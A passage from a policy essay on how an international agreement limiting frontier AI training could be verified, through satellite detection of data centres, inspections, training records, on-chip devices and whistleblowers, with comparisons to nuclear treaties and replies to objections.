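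**Data centre detection** already works for large sites. Analysts look for cooling equipment, electrical substations and waste heat in satellite images, and compare what they find with building permits and power use. This needs no permission from the host and reveals little beyond a site's position and size, but it cannot show what the chips are computing. A state could use many small sites, or hide chips inside a factory that already needs a lot of power, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that hidden capacity becomes impractical to detect as the threshold falls. Power use will also become a weaker clue as chips become more efficient. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per watt has risen by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the same computing power would need less than a quarter of the electricity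 in five years.

**On-site inspection** allows inspectors to count chips, look for tampering and confirm that machines are switched off, but it also exposes a data centre's layout and security to foreigners. The draft therefore allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. After a request for a challenge inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials would watch the exits during that time. The host could erase records in 24 hours, but could not remove thousands of chips unnoticed. Inspectors do similar work at nuclear and chemical plants, but no international body has the right to inspect AI data centres.

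**Records of training runs** would show whether a developer used more compute than it declared, or a forbidden method. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to check the result. This layer would reveal more to inspectors than any other because the records include training code and data, so the draft keeps those at the site and logs every access. A developer could cheat by falsifying records, splitting one large run into several small ones, or describing training as ordinary use. Companies keep such records for themselves, and some laws require them to report on their models, but the UN brief stresses that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

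**Devices on chips** could report where a chip is and what kind of work it is doing, or switch it off remotely. They could be designed to tell inspectors only whether the owner was keeping the rules, but design flaws would let a rival spy on the owner or disable the chips. China already suspects American technology of containing backdoors. Owners could also break the security or refuse the software update that activates it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop devices that could withstand attack by a capable state, with weaker versions possible in months. Plan A predicts that suitable monitoring technology for data centres will be ready in one or two years. Inspectors could insist on slow cables between chips sooner, a cruder method that would restrict training more than running a finished model, because training needs far more data traffic between chips.

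**Whistleblowers** can expose things that cameras would miss, such as a secret research team or falsified records, but they may also expose military secrets unrelated to the treaty. A government can discourage leaks by keeping a project small, choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, so the draft offers asylum to relatives too. Some countries protect whistleblowers at home, and EU law covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, but no treaty protects someone who reports a government's secret AI project to a foreign inspector. Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, where speaking to foreigners is more dangerous, and Chinese negotiators might welcome that imbalance more than American ones.

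Several weak layers can work well together. If each of the six had a one in five chance of catching a particular cheat, and they failed independently, at least one would succeed 74 per cent of the time, well above the one in three needed in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. But the layers would not be fully independent, since a government that controls a site, its staff and its records can defeat several at once.

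Hidden research is harder to detect than hidden chips because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher and colleagues list 28 possible mechanisms for checking limits on research, some aimed at covert projects. They propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in organisations that used to do frontier research. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this practical, although many more people have the basic skills.

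### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear comparison works best for production. Frontier training, like uranium enrichment, needs large, expensive facilities, and its supply chain is even narrower. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies for many steps in making AI chips. Some of the IAEA's equipment would also be useful. The agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and monitors over 700 facilities.

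But physics sets the amount of material a bomb needs. The IAEA has long treated eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one, and its inspectors need not worry that new research will reduce this to a few grams. The computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability can fall almost that sharply every few years. Trained models are also much easier to spread than plutonium, because a thief can make a thousand copies of a stolen one. And nearly all AI chips have innocent uses, so inspectors must judge what a chip is doing as well as where it is.

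Belfield answers the criticism that AI is intangible software by arguing that training depends on physical equipment, which states can monitor. This is a good reply for models that don't exist yet, but it doesn't help with a model that somebody has already released. Critics also say that governments don't agree on the danger of AI, as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that tests by AI safety institutes will supply the evidence. So far, the tests have produced evidence faster than governments have reached agreement.

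Under the NPT, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members agreed not to build any, whereas Scher and colleagues want to restrain the two AI leaders, the United States and China, first. The START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow cut their own arsenals and inspected each other's, are a better model for those two countries. The NPT is a more useful model for bringing in other countries.

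### Three objections

States may refuse inspection, but Scher and colleagues note that states have accepted it before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor designated missile factories for 13 years, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START. The missile inspectors mostly watched the factory gates, whereas AI inspectors would need to know what was happening inside. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects AI in mobile devices such as weapons to pose the worst political difficulties, so an agreement on large data centres should be easier than one on drones.

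Friedman's more basic criticism is that Plan A assumes the political change on which everything else depends. Its authors seem to know this, since he reports that they individually give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Scher and colleagues likewise concede that the political will did not exist in 2025, but argue that leaders would find it if they understood the danger. The objection is right for now, but public and official opinion can change quickly after a disaster, and having an agreement already drafted would then be useful.

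Others object that a pause rewards whoever cheats. Plan A estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would lead to others. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If each matched an H100, together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Scher and colleagues say the risk depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

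Plan A argues that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is more plausible under Plan A than under a complete halt, because the legal projects keep advancing with nearly all the world's chips and a hidden one falls further behind. Under a halt, the legal projects would not be pulling ahead. The drawback of Plan A is that the legal projects become more dangerous, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

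The third objection is that enforcement concentrates power. Officials who can track chips and researchers could use that power against political opponents, and a council of two countries would decide which technology everyone else may have. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They also propose limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control. These safeguards would be more convincing if other countries had votes on the council.

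Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the fear that governments would have to watch everyone's computer. The largest successful decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret. That is reassuring today, but if algorithms became nine times more efficient in two years, as the earlier trend implies, the share would fall to about 1 per cent.

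### What institutes could build before a treaty

Research institutes can count chips without a treaty. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an open database of sales, last updated on 24 November 2026, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A register could therefore cover most of that computing power by starting with those five firms. The biggest gap in the data is in China. In early 2025, a separate Epoch AI dataset covered 10 to 20 per cent of the computing power in chip clusters worldwide, but only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. A Chinese institute could help fill this gap by publishing comparable figures, if its government allowed it.

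Export controls already produce some of the records needed to check compliance. The licensing threshold in the American rule of November 2026 is about 47 times higher than the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The licences also serve American policy rather than a shared agreement, but officials are learning to measure clusters in units that a treaty could use.

Engineers could test the monitoring devices now. An institute could install them in a university cluster, invite outsiders to cheat and publish how often they succeeded. It could also hold a mock inspection in which one team hides a training run and another tries to find it from power use, network traffic and records. The American and Chinese institutes could each run these tests at home and exchange only the results. Harack argues that such early work lowers the cost of a later agreement and eases security concerns,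 so it could make states more willing to negotiate.

Governments will also want ways to check compliance that do not depend on the other side's cooperation. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. Researchers outside government can help by testing how small a data centre they can find with commercial satellite images. It is unclear whether a data centre with 1,000 chips can be detected, and these tests would provide a measured detection rate.

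Finke suggests asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks worry them and which methods would address each one. This requires no equipment. He expects contradictory answers at first, but even those would help negotiators see which conditions for lifting a limit both countries' experts might accept, and which would lead to the deadlock that could end his five-year agreement.
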